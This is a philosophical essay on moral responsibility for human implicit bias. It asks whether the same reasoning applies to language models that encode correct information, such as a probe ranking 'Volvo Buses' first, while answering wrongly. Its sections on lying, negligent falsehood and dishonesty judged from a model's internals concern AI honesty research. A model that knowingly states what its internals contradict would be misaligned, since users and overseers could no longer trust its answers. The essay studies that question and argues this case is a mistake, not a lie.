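# Responsibility for implicit bias and for knowledge that AI models encode but do not report

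## The two cases and what it means to answer for something

Implicit bias is the influence of automatic associations about social groups on what people judge and do, and it affects even people who sincerely reject those associations. Philosophers disagree about whether such people are responsible for it, because introspection may not reveal the associations to them, although tests and records can. Research on language models, the AI systems that generate text, has found what seems to be a similar case. A model's internal computations can carry information that its answers leave out, and researchers can read that information with the right instrument. Should the model, or the company that built it, answer for that information? The debate about implicit bias may help settle this if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

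### Professor P and the Volvo B58

Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford (2017), in *Responsibility for implicit bias*, describe an invented academic, Professor P. She is active in anti-racist and feminist causes, believes that her students deserve equal consideration, and has not thought much about her own conduct because nothing seems wrong with it. Like many people psychologists have studied, she also associates white people with intellect and Black people with negative evaluations. When Black and white students hand in equally good work, she rates the Black students' work slightly lower. She is also a little less warm and patient with them. Her colleagues do the same, and as the effects add up, fewer Black students reach the top of the class or go on to further study. The parts of her story come from published experiments, and Holroyd and colleagues regard her as typical.

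The other case comes from an experiment in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every BMW answer below them. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is information that a model's internal states encode but its answers do not express.

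Professor P's unreported association distorts the marks she gives, and the view she professes is the better one. Gemma has the opposite problem, because its unreported ranking is correct but does not affect its answer, which is wrong.

Models can also have biases. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses "implicit bias" for a bias that a model encodes in its internal mechanisms without directly expressing it in its output on realistic tasks. P's case differs slightly, because her bias does show in her marks if someone adds them up. Her bias is closer to an unverbalized bias, which is a factor that measurably shifts a model's decisions but that the model's written reasoning does not cite as a reason. A conclusion about any one of these may not hold for the others.

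### How the IAT and the probe work

An implicit attitude is an automatic association or evaluation, measured indirectly, that may conflict with what the person sincerely professes. "Implicit bias" means an implicit attitude about a social group, or the influence of that attitude on judgement and behaviour. An older definition, given by the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji in 1995, describes implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people miss or misidentify when they introspect (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, 2015). It is better to leave unawareness out of the definition, because the dispute is partly about how much people are aware of. Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford point out in *What is implicit bias?* (2017) that a person might be unaware of the bias itself, of its influence on a decision, or of where it came from. Professor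 P seems to be unaware of all three. But few people know where their ordinary opinions came from either, so ignorance of the source can hardly be what makes an attitude implicit.

The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The person taking it sees words or pictures one at a time and sorts each by pressing one of two keys, as quickly and accurately as possible. In one stage of a race IAT, one key stands for "white or positive" and the other for "Black or negative". In another stage, the pairings switch to "white or negative" and "Black or positive". Nobody asks the person for an opinion about race. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* describes a standard form with seven blocks of trials, four of which use pairings like these. The result depends mainly on the difference in the person's speed between the two sets of pairings.

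Suppose that Professor P takes 700 milliseconds on average when "white" shares a key with "positive", and 850 milliseconds when "Black" does. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* explains that the usual score, D, divides this 150-millisecond difference by the standard deviation of the person's response times across all the critical trials. If P's standard deviation is 300 milliseconds, then D = 150 / 300 = 0.5. Psychologists infer from her slower responses (and any extra errors) in the second pairing that she associates Black people with negative evaluations more readily than she does white people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a review of over 700,000 test-takers in which more than 70% of white participants showed this pattern.

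The test records response times and errors. Researchers infer the association from these, but other things can also affect the times. For instance, older people tend to show more bias on the race IAT than younger people, but this may be because they have weaker control over their responses rather than stronger preferences.

A probe reads a model more directly, from its internal states. A language model breaks text into small units called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the model's internal states. After the last layer, the model turns them into probabilities for the next token, which determine what a user sees.

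To train their probe, Gekhman and colleagues used about 2,000 questions on facts such as who made a product or wrote a book. Where the model's default answer was correct, they kept it as a positive example, then sampled more answers until they found a wrong one to serve as the negative example. They fed each question and answer back into the model and recorded the internal state, h. They then fitted a linear classifier:

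probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until correct answers tend to score high and incorrect ones low. The researchers trained a probe for every layer, used a separate set of questions to choose the best layer, and tested that layer's probe on about 1,700 new questions.

Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The Volvo question had two correct and four incorrect candidates, which makes eight pairs. The model's answer probabilities put three of the eight in the right order (K = 0.375), and the probe's scores put all eight in the right order (K = 1). When the researchers instead prompted Gemma to judge whether each candidate was correct, it got five of eight, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied. So asking the model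 a different question recovers some of the missing information without a probe. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465, however, so it would be an exaggeration to describe Gemma as internally sure of the answer.

Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) mention that the IAT does not depend on introspective access to the associations it measures, and a probe similarly bypasses the model's stated answer. However, a tester can score an IAT without knowing whether any association is accurate, but has to train this kind of probe on answers already marked right or wrong.

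### Three questions in the word "responsible"

Asking whether Professor P is responsible might only mean asking whether her marking helped to cause the shortage of Black students at the top of the class. Holroyd and colleagues set that causal question apart from three moral ones:

- Attributability: does the attitude or act reflect well or badly on her?
- Blameworthiness: does she deserve blame or sanction for it?
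- Forward-looking responsibility: what must she do to prevent or repair the harm, whether or not she is to blame?

The answers can differ. One can judge that somebody is cruel without deciding whether the cruelty is her fault. P might owe her students a second marking even if it would be unfair to blame her for the original marks. Whether anyone should voice blame is a separate question.

The answers may differ even more for Gemma. A wrong answer reflects badly on a model at least in the way a wrong reading reflects badly on a thermometer, but attributability requires more, because it concerns what an act shows about an agent. Gemma may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. Someone, most obviously the developer, could still have a duty to correct its wrong answers.

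Some philosophers, including Gary Watson and Angela Smith, use "accountability" for blameworthiness, in contrast to attributability. Zheng, in *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore*, uses it for the forward-looking question of how to share the burdens of repair, and puts blameworthiness under attributability. A reader could easily mistake a claim about repair for a claim about blame. From here on, the three terms in the list keep the meanings given there, and "accountability" appears only in discussions of an author's own usage.

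Being responsible for having a state is also different from being responsible for what it does. P may be to blame for the marks even if she is not to blame for picking up an association from the society around her. In the Volvo case, it is good that the model encodes the fact that Volvo Buses makes the B58, so any complaint has to be about the answer.

Sometimes there may be no distinct state to object to. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson describes a simple program that predicts whether someone is good with computers by taking a majority vote among the people closest in age in its training data. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will predict the same of older newcomers, although it contains no rule about old people. Johnson argues that some human biases work the same way, influencing what a person believes and does without being represented anywhere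 in the person's mind. If so, looking for a stored stereotype, by introspection or with a probe, will sometimes find nothing, and in those cases responsibility could attach only to conduct.

### Failing to report something without lying about it

When Professor P tells a colleague that she treats all her students alike, she is wrong but sincere. If she ought to have checked, she is negligent, which requires no intent to deceive. Holroyd and colleagues note that failing to report a bias does not prove that a person is unaware of it, since people leave things out of self-reports for various reasons. A person may therefore fail to report something she encodes out of ignorance, carelessness or deceit.

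For models, the verdict depends heavily on what counts as a belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that somebody accept it as true. They treat the answer a model gives when nothing pressures it to deceive as its belief, as long as its answers to related questions are consistent. Nothing pressured Gemma to deceive, and its most probable answer was "BMW". By this standard, Gemma believes the answer is "BMW", if it has a belief on the matter, and its answer is a mistake rather than a lie.

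*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) could support the opposite verdict. It defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false, in cases where researchers can determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true. Where they cannot, it treats honesty as "operationally undefined". The probe gave "BMW" a score of 0.024, so anyone who takes the probe to show what Gemma assesses as true would have to call the answer dishonest. That conclusion seems premature, because the probe shows that researchers can extract a correct ranking from the internal states, but not that the model used the ranking and then answered against it.

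In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a standard that does not require deciding what an AI system believes. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. The assessment considers what information the system had access to and what AI systems of the time could understand, but not why the system made the statement. The Volvo answer might qualify, depending largely on what counts as access. Gemma had access to the answer if it is enough that an outside probe can extract the information. Its access is much less clear if the model must be able to use the information when it answers.

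Evans and colleagues also give the example of a company spokesperson who says something that she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say that the company lied, although she did not. When an AI system produces a negligent falsehood, they suggest holding either the developers or the "principals" who instruct the system responsible, depending on whose failure it mostly was.

### The argument by analogy

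The argument from Professor P to the model can now be stated in full.

1. Professor P has an implicit attitude that introspection does not reveal to her, and it lowers the marks she gives to Black students.
2. She could detect it indirectly, from research on people like her or from the pattern of her own marks, and could limit its effects, for example by marking without names. It is reasonable to expect her to do so.
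3. If an agent can detect and manage a state by indirect means, and it is reasonable to expect this of the agent, then the agent is responsible for what results from leaving the state unmanaged, even if introspection does not reveal it.
4. So Professor P is responsible for the lower marks.
5. Some language models encode information that bears on a question and that their answers do not express.
6. The model, or its developer, can detect this information by indirect means and bring it to bear on the answers, and it is reasonable to expect this.
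7. No other difference between Professor P and the model, or its developer, matters to responsibility.
8. So the model, or its developer, is responsible for answers that leave the information out.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, and the version above combines ideas from separate literatures. Williams (2022), in *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, comes closest. Williams argues that if it is appropriate to hold a person responsible for an implicit bias that affects hiring, then responsibility does not seem to require consciousness, and an AI system could meet at least the condition of being able to recognise reasons. This supports part of premise 7, but Williams does not discuss information that a model encodes and fails to report. Johnson compares human and algorithmic biases in detail, noting that software trained on web text pairs female names with family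 words, much as people do on indirect tests. Johnson covers how biases arise, how they operate and how to reduce them, but not who should answer for latent knowledge.

"Responsible" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means forward-looking responsibility, premise 3 is fairly modest, and the conclusion is mainly about who should test models and correct their answers. If it means blameworthiness, premise 3 is at the centre of the dispute over implicit bias, and anyone defending premise 7 also has to address the doubt that a language model can deserve blame.

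The phrase "or its developer" in premise 6 also needs scrutiny. Professor P can take an IAT herself and look through her own marks, but researchers, not Gemma, trained the probe, using answers already labelled as right or wrong. Premise 6 is much easier to accept for a developer, which can run such tests. But a developer could never learn the model's states by introspection, so its position is closer to that of P's university, which could audit her marks, than to P's.

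## Philosophical arguments: does being unaware excuse?

Under Premise 3, people are responsible for failing to manage states that they could have detected indirectly, even if introspection does not reveal them. Washington and Kelly's *Who's Responsible for This?* quotes a well-known opposing passage from Jennifer Saul's 2013 paper on women in philosophy. Saul writes that people do not deserve blame for an implicit bias if they are completely unaware of it and it results solely from living in a sexist culture. They do not become blameworthy as soon as they learn that they are probably biased, because the knowledge does not give them instant control. But Saul accepts that we may blame people who know they are likely to be biased and fail to seek and use remedies.

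Saul excuses people for having a bias, not for acting on it. Holroyd (2012) accepts that people are not responsible for merely having biases they are unaware of, but argues that they may still be responsible for letting those biases influence what they do.

She also doubts that culture alone explains the influence. People show different amounts of bias on indirect tests, and Devine and colleagues found in 2002 that people who wanted to avoid prejudice purely for its own sake showed less bias than people who were partly or wholly motivated by worry about disapproval. If someone's values help determine how much bias shows in her behaviour, Saul's second condition fails for that behaviour. But the finding is only suggestive, because the same upbringing could produce both the values and the weaker bias.

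On Saul's view, whether we can blame Professor P for doing nothing depends on what P has learned about implicit bias, which the story doesn't specify. P may have read nothing about it, or she may have read a good deal and assumed it was about other people.

### Three ways to be aware of a bias

"Completely unaware" could mean several things. Holroyd (2014), in *Awareness of Implicit Bias?*, suggests that some disputes about whether people are aware of their biases arise because the two sides have different kinds of awareness in mind. She separates three:

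- Introspective awareness is knowing one's own state from the inside, by a route that an observer does not have. P would have it if she noticed, on seeing a Black student's name, that she was expecting weaker work.
- Inferential awareness is knowing that one probably has a state because research shows that people like oneself have it. P would have it if she read the studies and concluded that she was unlikely to be an exception.
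- Observational awareness is knowing of a state by noticing a pattern in one's own behaviour. P would have it if she compared her marks with those of a colleague who had not seen the names, and found that hers were lower for Black students.

People who cannot detect a bias through introspection may still be aware of it in other ways. People who take an IAT are often surprised by the result, which suggests that they had learned little about their biases through introspection. But in *Bias, Awareness and Imperfect Cognitions* (2014), Holroyd argues that the awareness relevant to responsibility is awareness that one's actions are biased. People can have this awareness without finding the bias in their own minds, and she thinks they should have it.

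Whether people are to blame for their ignorance depends on the reason for it. A person might be deceiving herself, avoiding inconvenient evidence, or trusting misleading evidence from introspection. Holroyd and colleagues regard all three kinds of ignorance as culpable to some degree. P's ignorance seems to be of the last kind. Nothing about her conduct feels wrong to her, so she has not examined it.

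Observational awareness can be hard to get, however. One slightly low mark looks like ordinary variation, and Holroyd and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to tell whether bias affected any single case. Adding up a year of marks would not be enough for P either. It would show her that Black students had scored lower, but she would expect that if she sincerely thought their work was a little weaker. She needs an independent judgement of the same essays, and she has to know enough to seek one. *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Biases* also raises the possibility that awareness and responsibility both vary from one bias to the next, so a verdict on P's marking might not apply to her impatience in conversation, for example.

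### Knowing that a bias exists and knowing what it does

P seems to lack awareness of the bias itself, its source and its influence. In *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, Berger calls these three kinds of awareness "content", "source" and "impact" awareness, terms from the psychologists Gawronski, Hofmann and Wilbur. Someone who has just seen her IAT result might accept that she has the association and guess that she got it from her culture, but not know which of her decisions it has affected.

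Perhaps, then, people are responsible only for acts whose influences they are aware of. Holroyd sets out the argument in this form:

1. Individuals are responsible for a decision or action only if they are aware of how their mental states influenced it.
2. They are not aware of the influence of implicit bias.
3. So they are not responsible for actions that implicit bias influences.

She thinks premise 2 is false of some people, who do notice that they are falling short of their own standards. She mainly objects to premise 1, which would excuse almost everything, because even careful deliberation has influences that the person is unaware of. People who say unawareness excuses implicit bias usually want to contrast it with ordinary wrongdoing, for which we are responsible, but premise 1 would excuse ordinary wrongdoing too.

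This is a reason not to require that people know about every influence on their action, but a weaker requirement might survive, that they know the facts that make the action wrong. A landlord who turns a family away out of open racism may not realise that he is also hungry and in a hurry, but he knows that he is rejecting them because of their race. P does not know that race affects the marks she gives. The weaker requirement would therefore excuse her but not him. Neil Levy's view, discussed in the next section, is close to this requirement.

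Better knowledge of her own associations might not help P meet this requirement. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* points out that people can estimate their implicit associations to some degree and still not realise how or when these affect their behaviour. But P does not need to know which essays she has marked unfairly to protect her students, because she can protect all of them by marking without names.

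### What a person should have been aware of

In *Who Knew? Responsibility Without Awareness* (2009), George Sher argues against what he calls the "searchlight view", the idea that people are responsible only for what they are conscious of doing. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book describes some of his nine counterexamples. Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics, and shoots her own son, thinking he is a burglar. Julian lets his mind wander to his girlfriend and steers a ferry onto rocks marked on the chart. Neither knew at that moment that they were doing anything wrong, but most of us would hold both responsible.

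Sher proposes asking whether the agent should have been aware that the act was wrong or foolish. On its own, this does not explain much. Julian broke one rule by hitting the rocks and, on this proposal, a second by not noticing them, and he was unaware of breaking either. If the puzzle is how anyone can be responsible for a wrong they did not know they were committing, the second wrong seems to raise the same puzzle again. We also need to know how much we can fairly expect people to notice.

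Sher sees the difficulty, and his full condition is more demanding. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* summary, someone who unknowingly does wrong is responsible if she had evidence that the act was wrong, her failure to recognise this fell below an applicable standard, and the failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is. Her failure falls below the standard only if she could have recognised the problem, given her actual cognitive abilities, and needed to recognise it to do her duty.

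P probably meets this condition. She has a duty to mark fairly, and she can hardly fulfil it without knowing whether she does. As an academic, she could understand the studies or ask a colleague to mark a sample. Her failure to do either seems to come from confidence in her good intentions, which is certainly part of who she is. Whether she had evidence is doubtful. It is easy to say she did if published research counts, but much harder if she must already have come across the evidence.

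A reviewer in Jotwell, writing from the standpoint of criminal law, observes that hardly anyone wants to punish every person who falls below an objective standard. Defenders of punishing negligence usually want to punish the culpably indifferent but not the stupid or the clumsy, and the reviewer has not seen a fair basis for drawing that line. *Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility* (2011) agrees with much of Sher's book but raises the worry that his account may justify only a fairly superficial kind of responsibility.

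If panic is part of Joliet's character, we learn something about her from the shooting. Likewise, if complacency is part of P's character, we learn something about P from her marks. This is a good case for attributability, but it is less clearly a case for blameworthiness, since people do not choose to be panicky or complacent.

A stricter tradition avoids the problem by tracing blame back to an earlier moment when the person knew what she was doing. A drunk driver may be unable to notice a pedestrian, but he knew earlier that he was drinking and would be driving home. P has no obvious moment of this kind, because she never decided against checking her marks, so a strict tracing account would probably excuse her. It would excuse many other people too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that volitionism, the strictest position, implies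 that we should revise most of our ordinary judgements of blame. Philosophers are still debating this. Michael Zimmerman, one of the people to whom Sher attributes the searchlight view, published *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* in 2022, and Robichaud's (2025) review of it says that philosophers had long neglected the subject until about 25 years ago.

### The hiring committee of 1980 and 2014

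Washington and Kelly use ordinary excuses to try to work out what it is fair to expect. Ignorance normally excuses a person who did not know that she was doing something, or why, unless she is responsible for her ignorance. They illustrate the exception with Cate, who eats her roommate's bake-sale cookies while sleepwalking. She has an excuse if the sleepwalking was unexpected, but not if she took a large dose of a sleeping pill that she knew always makes her sleepwalk and binge.

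To apply the exception, we have to decide when someone is responsible for her ignorance. Washington and Kelly argue that this often depends on her role. A student who misses an exam because he never looked at the syllabus is responsible for not knowing the date, because it was his job to know it. Similarly, suppose a patient dies because his doctor has not kept up with medicine and has never heard of a fairly new procedure that would have saved him. We blame the doctor, but we would not blame her neighbour, who is not a doctor, for knowing just as little.

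They then imagine a hiring committee of three people from different years. One is an open racist, who is clearly to blame. The other two sincerely believe in racial equality but have implicit racial biases they do not know about. The woman from 1980 has never heard of implicit bias. The man from 2014 is vaguely aware of it, but has never looked into it or checked whether he is biased. All three read the résumés conscientiously, and all the candidates they choose to interview turn out to be white, although equally qualified people of many backgrounds applied.

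The verdict on the two egalitarians follows in three steps:

1. Neither knew about their own bias or its effect on the shortlist, so each has the beginnings of an excuse.
2. By 2014 there was a large body of research on implicit bias, including research on how to limit it. Someone in charge of hiring could have known about this and ought to have. He could then have covered up the names on the résumés, for example. In 1980 the research did not exist.
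3. So the man is responsible for his ignorance and loses the excuse, while the woman keeps hers. He deserves considerably more blame for the same decision.

Washington and Kelly call this an externalist view, because some of the knowledge that matters to blame is outside the head of the person we are blaming, even when it is knowledge about her own mind. They compare the situation to blood pressure. Nobody can reliably feel their blood pressure or lower it at will, and in Shakespeare's day nobody could have had a duty to monitor it. A well-informed adult today arguably has that duty, because other people have discovered what blood pressure means and how to measure it.

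One might reply that people with identical minds deserve identical blame. The story does not quite test this, because the two egalitarians are only "roughly" alike. The man has heard of implicit bias, so we could be blaming him for ignoring a hint that the woman never had, and that hint is a difference between their minds. In a proper test, he would never have heard of it either. Washington and Kelly seem committed to blaming him even then, since they blame their doctor, who had never heard of the new procedure.

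If the doctor stops reading medical journals in January, her mind, habits and negligence are the same whether somebody publishes the procedure in March or nobody ever invents it. Someone who ties blame to the mind can say that she is equally to blame for not reading in both cases, and that in the first she was also unlucky. Similarly, if the woman from 1980 would have been just as incurious in 2014, she is no better a person than the man.

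Washington and Kelly could accept most of this. They are judging actions, and they take no position on whether having implicit biases makes someone a bad person. The two egalitarians' conduct could reflect the same things about them, even if one deserves more blame for the shortlist. Ordinary practice supports their view of blame, because we do not blame a doctor for a death that nobody could have prevented. But their view implies that a stranger's research can make a person blameworthy without any change in her, which some people will find hard to accept.

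Another worry is that the view penalises the wrong people, since those who take the trouble to learn about implicit bias become answerable for their own. Washington and Kelly accept this for people whose roles give them no duty to learn about it, and who are excused as long as they know nothing. They place the duty first on those who control access to opportunities, such as people who hire, social workers and teachers. That includes P, so she could not excuse herself by saying she had never looked into the subject. Washington and Kelly do not say exactly which roles carry the duty, or how much research there must be before it begins.

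### Could anyone have known in 1980?

The contrast between the two years depends on the claim that in 1980 nobody knew the relevant facts. Madva (2017) disputes this in *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*. In the 1947 film *Gentleman's Agreement*, which won the Academy Award for Best Picture, a woman proposes an exposé of antisemitism and is then visibly dismayed when the reporter tells her that he will pose as a Jew. Two white journalists, Ray Sprigle and John Howard Griffin, later darkened their skin, lived as Black men, and published widely read accounts of how people had treated them. Feminists and race theorists were also writing about such behavior, though their work usually received less recognition.

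Holroyd and colleagues also argue that people subjected to racial bias were describing it long before the IAT, and that anyone who listened had a reason to examine their own conduct more closely. So observational awareness was possible in 1980, even though inferential awareness, which requires the research, was not.

Washington and Kelly anticipate an objection like this. They agree that an observant person could have noticed something suspicious about the hiring, but say that she could not have known anything very specific about the psychological processes behind it. That is true, but she may not have needed to. She could have covered the names on résumés without knowing any psychology, as long as she suspected that the names might be making a difference. The research gave people much stronger grounds for that suspicion, and it is reasonable to demand more effort from people who have stronger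 grounds. This supports Madva's conclusion that the woman from 1980 was less blameworthy than the man from 2014, but not blameless.

### Unnoticed moods

Madva compares implicit biases to moods to argue that awareness, control and responsibility all come in degrees. For example, Gertie feels grumpy but has not noticed her mood and does not know what caused it. The mood leads her to roll her eyes at a colleague and interrupt him. The colleague would be justified in holding this against her.

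Levy mentions in passing a similar example, in which George is short with his colleagues because he has been under stress, and suggests that this might excuse him. Madva considers what happens when George apologises. His colleagues would probably say that it was all right and that they knew things had been difficult. They would be less likely to say that he had nothing to apologise for. In Madva's words, "moods mitigate, not exonerate," so the stress makes George less blameworthy but not blameless.

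Madva thinks implicit biases are similar because people often feel them without attending to them. Part of the evidence is that people can predict their own IAT results fairly well, as a later section explains. Madva also uses an anecdote from the psychologist Virginia Valian. A tree surgeon came to look at a damaged tree, and Valian asked all the questions while a man called J stood by silently, thinking about something else. The surgeon addressed every answer to J. The surgeon may have meant no harm, but he could see and hear who was asking, and Madva doubts that he would have been completely baffled if Valian had pointed it out. If people like him are partly aware of what they are doing, they are partly responsible for it.

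Ordinary people seem to agree that awareness makes a difference. Madva cites a 2010 study in which Cameron, Payne and Knobe described a manager who believes in equal treatment but sometimes unfairly denies promotions to African Americans. Some participants read that he had a subconscious dislike of African Americans and was unaware of it. Others read that he was aware of the dislike as a gut feeling and rejected it, but had difficulty controlling it. Participants judged the aware manager significantly more responsible and blameworthy.

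The comparison with moods fits P's impatience better than her marking. When she is impatient with a Black student, she may well feel a tension that she could have noticed, but she could give a mark that is slightly too low without feeling anything. Madva does describe moods that distort judgement, such as one that makes an interviewer dwell on the weaknesses of a résumé. But the interviewer feels the mood and may not notice the distortion. If P feels nothing unusual while marking, she has no partial awareness that could make her partly responsible, and the case against her has to rest on what she should have found out.

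### Hearing about one's own attitude from outside

Berger offers a different account of the evidence that people are aware of their implicit attitudes. He calls awareness of an attitude subjectively unmediated when it does not seem to involve inference or observation. For example, someone who asks himself where his father lives simply finds that he believes his father lives on Main Street. Awareness is subjectively mediated when it does seem to involve inference or observation, as when a patient accepts his psychiatrist's suggestion that he believes his father is to blame for all his problems. That belief explains the patient's past behaviour, but he learns of it much as he might learn that he has cirrhosis of the liver.

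Berger proposes that an attitude is explicit only if we have, or are disposed to have, unmediated awareness of it, and implicit only if our awareness of it is mediated or absent. The distinction between mediated and unmediated awareness is about how things seem to the person, and Berger allows that all self-knowledge might really depend on inferences we do not notice. The distinction therefore does not line up neatly with Holroyd's three kinds of awareness.

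Berger's main argument is that this lets us take people at their word. When Mahzarin Banaji, one of the IAT's pioneers, first took the test, she found it so hard to pair "Black" with "good" that her first thought was that something was wrong with the test. If she had already been aware of the association in the way she was aware of her ordinary opinions, her surprise would have been a kind of pretence. It is more plausible that she learned of it by observing her own responses on the test.

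*A Patchier Picture Still* raises a problem for the view that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing themselves. Participants have predicted their results before taking the test, when there was no test behaviour to observe. Berger replies that they could be inferring their results from past behaviour or from gut feelings, such as a sinking sensation in the stomach, and suggests asking them how they know. If they cite their past behaviour, their awareness is mediated. Until somebody asks, the prediction results seem compatible with both direct and mediated awareness.

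If Berger is right, P can be entirely honest in saying she treats her students alike. Levy has suggested instead that people may know their gut reactions but not report them, because they do not regard those reactions as their real attitudes. Berger objects that people who did this would still be less than forthcoming.

Berger sets aside the question of responsibility, but the comparison with cirrhosis suggests an answer. Once a doctor has diagnosed her cirrhosis, a patient cannot defend her drinking by saying that her liver feels fine. Before the diagnosis she has a better excuse, although if her skin had already turned yellow, we might ask why she didn't see a doctor sooner.

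## Philosophical arguments: control, and whether the bias is the agent's own

Suppose that Professor P takes an IAT and accepts the result, but the association does not go away just because she wants it to. It also seems foreign to her, because it conflicts with what she believes about her students. She may now have two excuses that do not depend on ignorance: that she cannot control the bias, and that it is not really hers.

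In *Leverhulme Lecture 2* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that implicit states often do not belong to a person in a way that justifies identifying her with them, and that she often lacks the control over their effects that responsibility requires.

### Neither beliefs nor associations

Levy's argument starts with psychology. On the standard account, an implicit attitude is a mere association, like the one between salt and pepper. No conclusions follow from an association, whereas a belief yields them in combination with other beliefs. An association also fades slowly when the two things stop appearing together, while decisive evidence can end a belief immediately.

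Levy, in *Am I A Racist?*, argues that implicit attitudes fall between mere associations and beliefs. In one experiment, participants would pay more for a sweater supposedly worn by a celebrity, but the price fell if they heard it had since been laundered. If participants were only adding up associations, the price should have risen, because people have positive associations with laundering. They seem to have made something like an inference that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind.

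Other experiments suggest that these attitudes are not beliefs either. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji taught participants that the members of one invented group mostly did good things and the members of another mostly did bad things. They then told some participants that the two groups' descriptions had been swapped by mistake. These participants reversed their explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones. In an experiment by Rozin and colleagues, participants preferred drinks sweetened from a jar labelled as sugar to drinks sweetened from a jar labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison", although they had watched both jars being filled from the same bag. Levy thinks the processes behind this reaction fail to register the word "not".

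Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains. They enter into only some inferences and respond to only some evidence. "Endorsement" here means that the state represents something as true, not that the person approves of it.

### The argument for excuse

Levy distrusts the intuition that P is obviously to blame, or obviously not. He thinks our intuitions about blame track beliefs and desires, so when we consider a biased act we tend to imagine an unconscious belief behind it, such as a secret conviction that women are less able. He proposes choosing a theory of responsibility on other grounds and then applying it mechanically, however odd the results. If he is right, intuitions cannot support either blaming P or excusing P.

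A second post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, also on Brains, applies this method to theories on which responsibility requires control. Levy does not mean conscious control. An improvising musician can be surprised by what she plays, and a tennis player adjusts to the surface and the weather without thinking about it, but both are responsible for what they do. Following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, he takes control to be a systematic sensitivity to reasons. Other theories ask whether an act expresses the agent's "real self", and Levy argues that these excuse her too. Together, his arguments run roughly as follows:

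1. A person is directly responsible for what makes her act wrong only if she controls that feature of the act, or if it expresses where she stands.
2. She controls the feature only if the process that produces it responds to reasons systematically.
3. Processes that involve implicit attitudes miss whole classes of reasons, so they do not meet this standard.
4. The feature expresses where she stands only if it comes from attitudes that are integrated with the rest of her outlook, so that she can revise them to fit what else she thinks.
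5. Implicit attitudes are not integrated in this way.
6. So she is not directly responsible for a wrong-making feature that comes from an implicit attitude.

Learning about the attitude does not integrate it. When P accepts her IAT result, she gains a belief about herself that she can use in reasoning and planning, but the association itself may stay the same. Gregg's participants likewise accepted the correction but kept their implicit attitudes. In a passage Brownstein quotes, Levy says it makes no sense to ask him to justify his implicit racism when he has spent his life trying to eradicate it.

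Levy's conclusion is limited to direct responsibility. In replies to readers on Brains, he accepts that people who discover they have an implicit attitude may become obliged to do something about it, and may be responsible if they do nothing. He recommends measures like the screens orchestras use to hide the sex of musicians at auditions. So he could accept that P is to blame for failing to hide her students' names, while denying that she is directly to blame for each low mark.

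### How patchy is too patchy?

Levy illustrates the control argument with a man who hires a less qualified man over a better qualified woman because implicit attitudes bias his selection. To control the sexism of his choice, he would have to be sensitive to the considerations that make it sexist. But his insensitivity to them explains the sexism, so he seems to lack control over it.

This argument might excuse too many people. An openly sexist employer is also unmoved by the woman's better qualifications, and nobody thinks this excuses him. Levy could reply that the open sexist registers her qualifications, decides against her anyway, and would decide differently given a strong enough reason, such as the threat of a lawsuit. The biased man cannot weigh her qualifications this way because he does not see that bias is affecting his judgment of them. In hiring experiments, participants choose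 a male candidate and cite his qualifications as the reason. When the experimenters give those qualifications to the woman instead, participants still choose the man and cite the qualifications he now has.

However, Levy also says that when people have time to think, implicit attitudes push them strongly against their explicit views only if the options are finely balanced or a plausible rationalisation is available. In the 2008 US presidential election, for example, people with high implicit but low explicit prejudice tended to abstain or vote for a third party rather than for Barack Obama's opponent. The biased employer would presumably hire a woman who was far better than her rivals, and P gives a brilliant essay by a Black student a high mark. Their judgement responds to large differences in merit but misses small ones. P therefore mostly controls her marking, though she may not control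 the last three points. Levy says that the failures of sensitivity put these processes well below any plausible threshold for control, but this depends on whether we are asking about her marking as a whole or about those three points.

*A Patchier Picture Still* disputes the psychology. In one experiment, participants who read a strong argument for hiring African American professors, based on their academic merits, showed less implicit bias afterwards than those who read a weak argument, based on the university's image. Both arguments mentioned African American professors equally often, so association alone does not explain the difference. In a related experiment by Gregg and colleagues, participants read a description of two invented tribes, and their implicit attitudes became less extreme after they read a description with the tribes swapped. The paper concludes that beliefs and implicit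 attitudes lie on an overlapping continuum, and that some ordinary beliefs respond to evidence less well than some implicit attitudes do.

This undermines Levy's claim that implicit attitudes are a separate kind of state, but he could give up that claim and still argue that many of them are too patchy for control. He would then have to judge each attitude separately. He might also have to excuse people who act on equally patchy beliefs, and few of us would want to excuse a bigot on the grounds that his bigotry doesn't respond to evidence.

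### Ecological control

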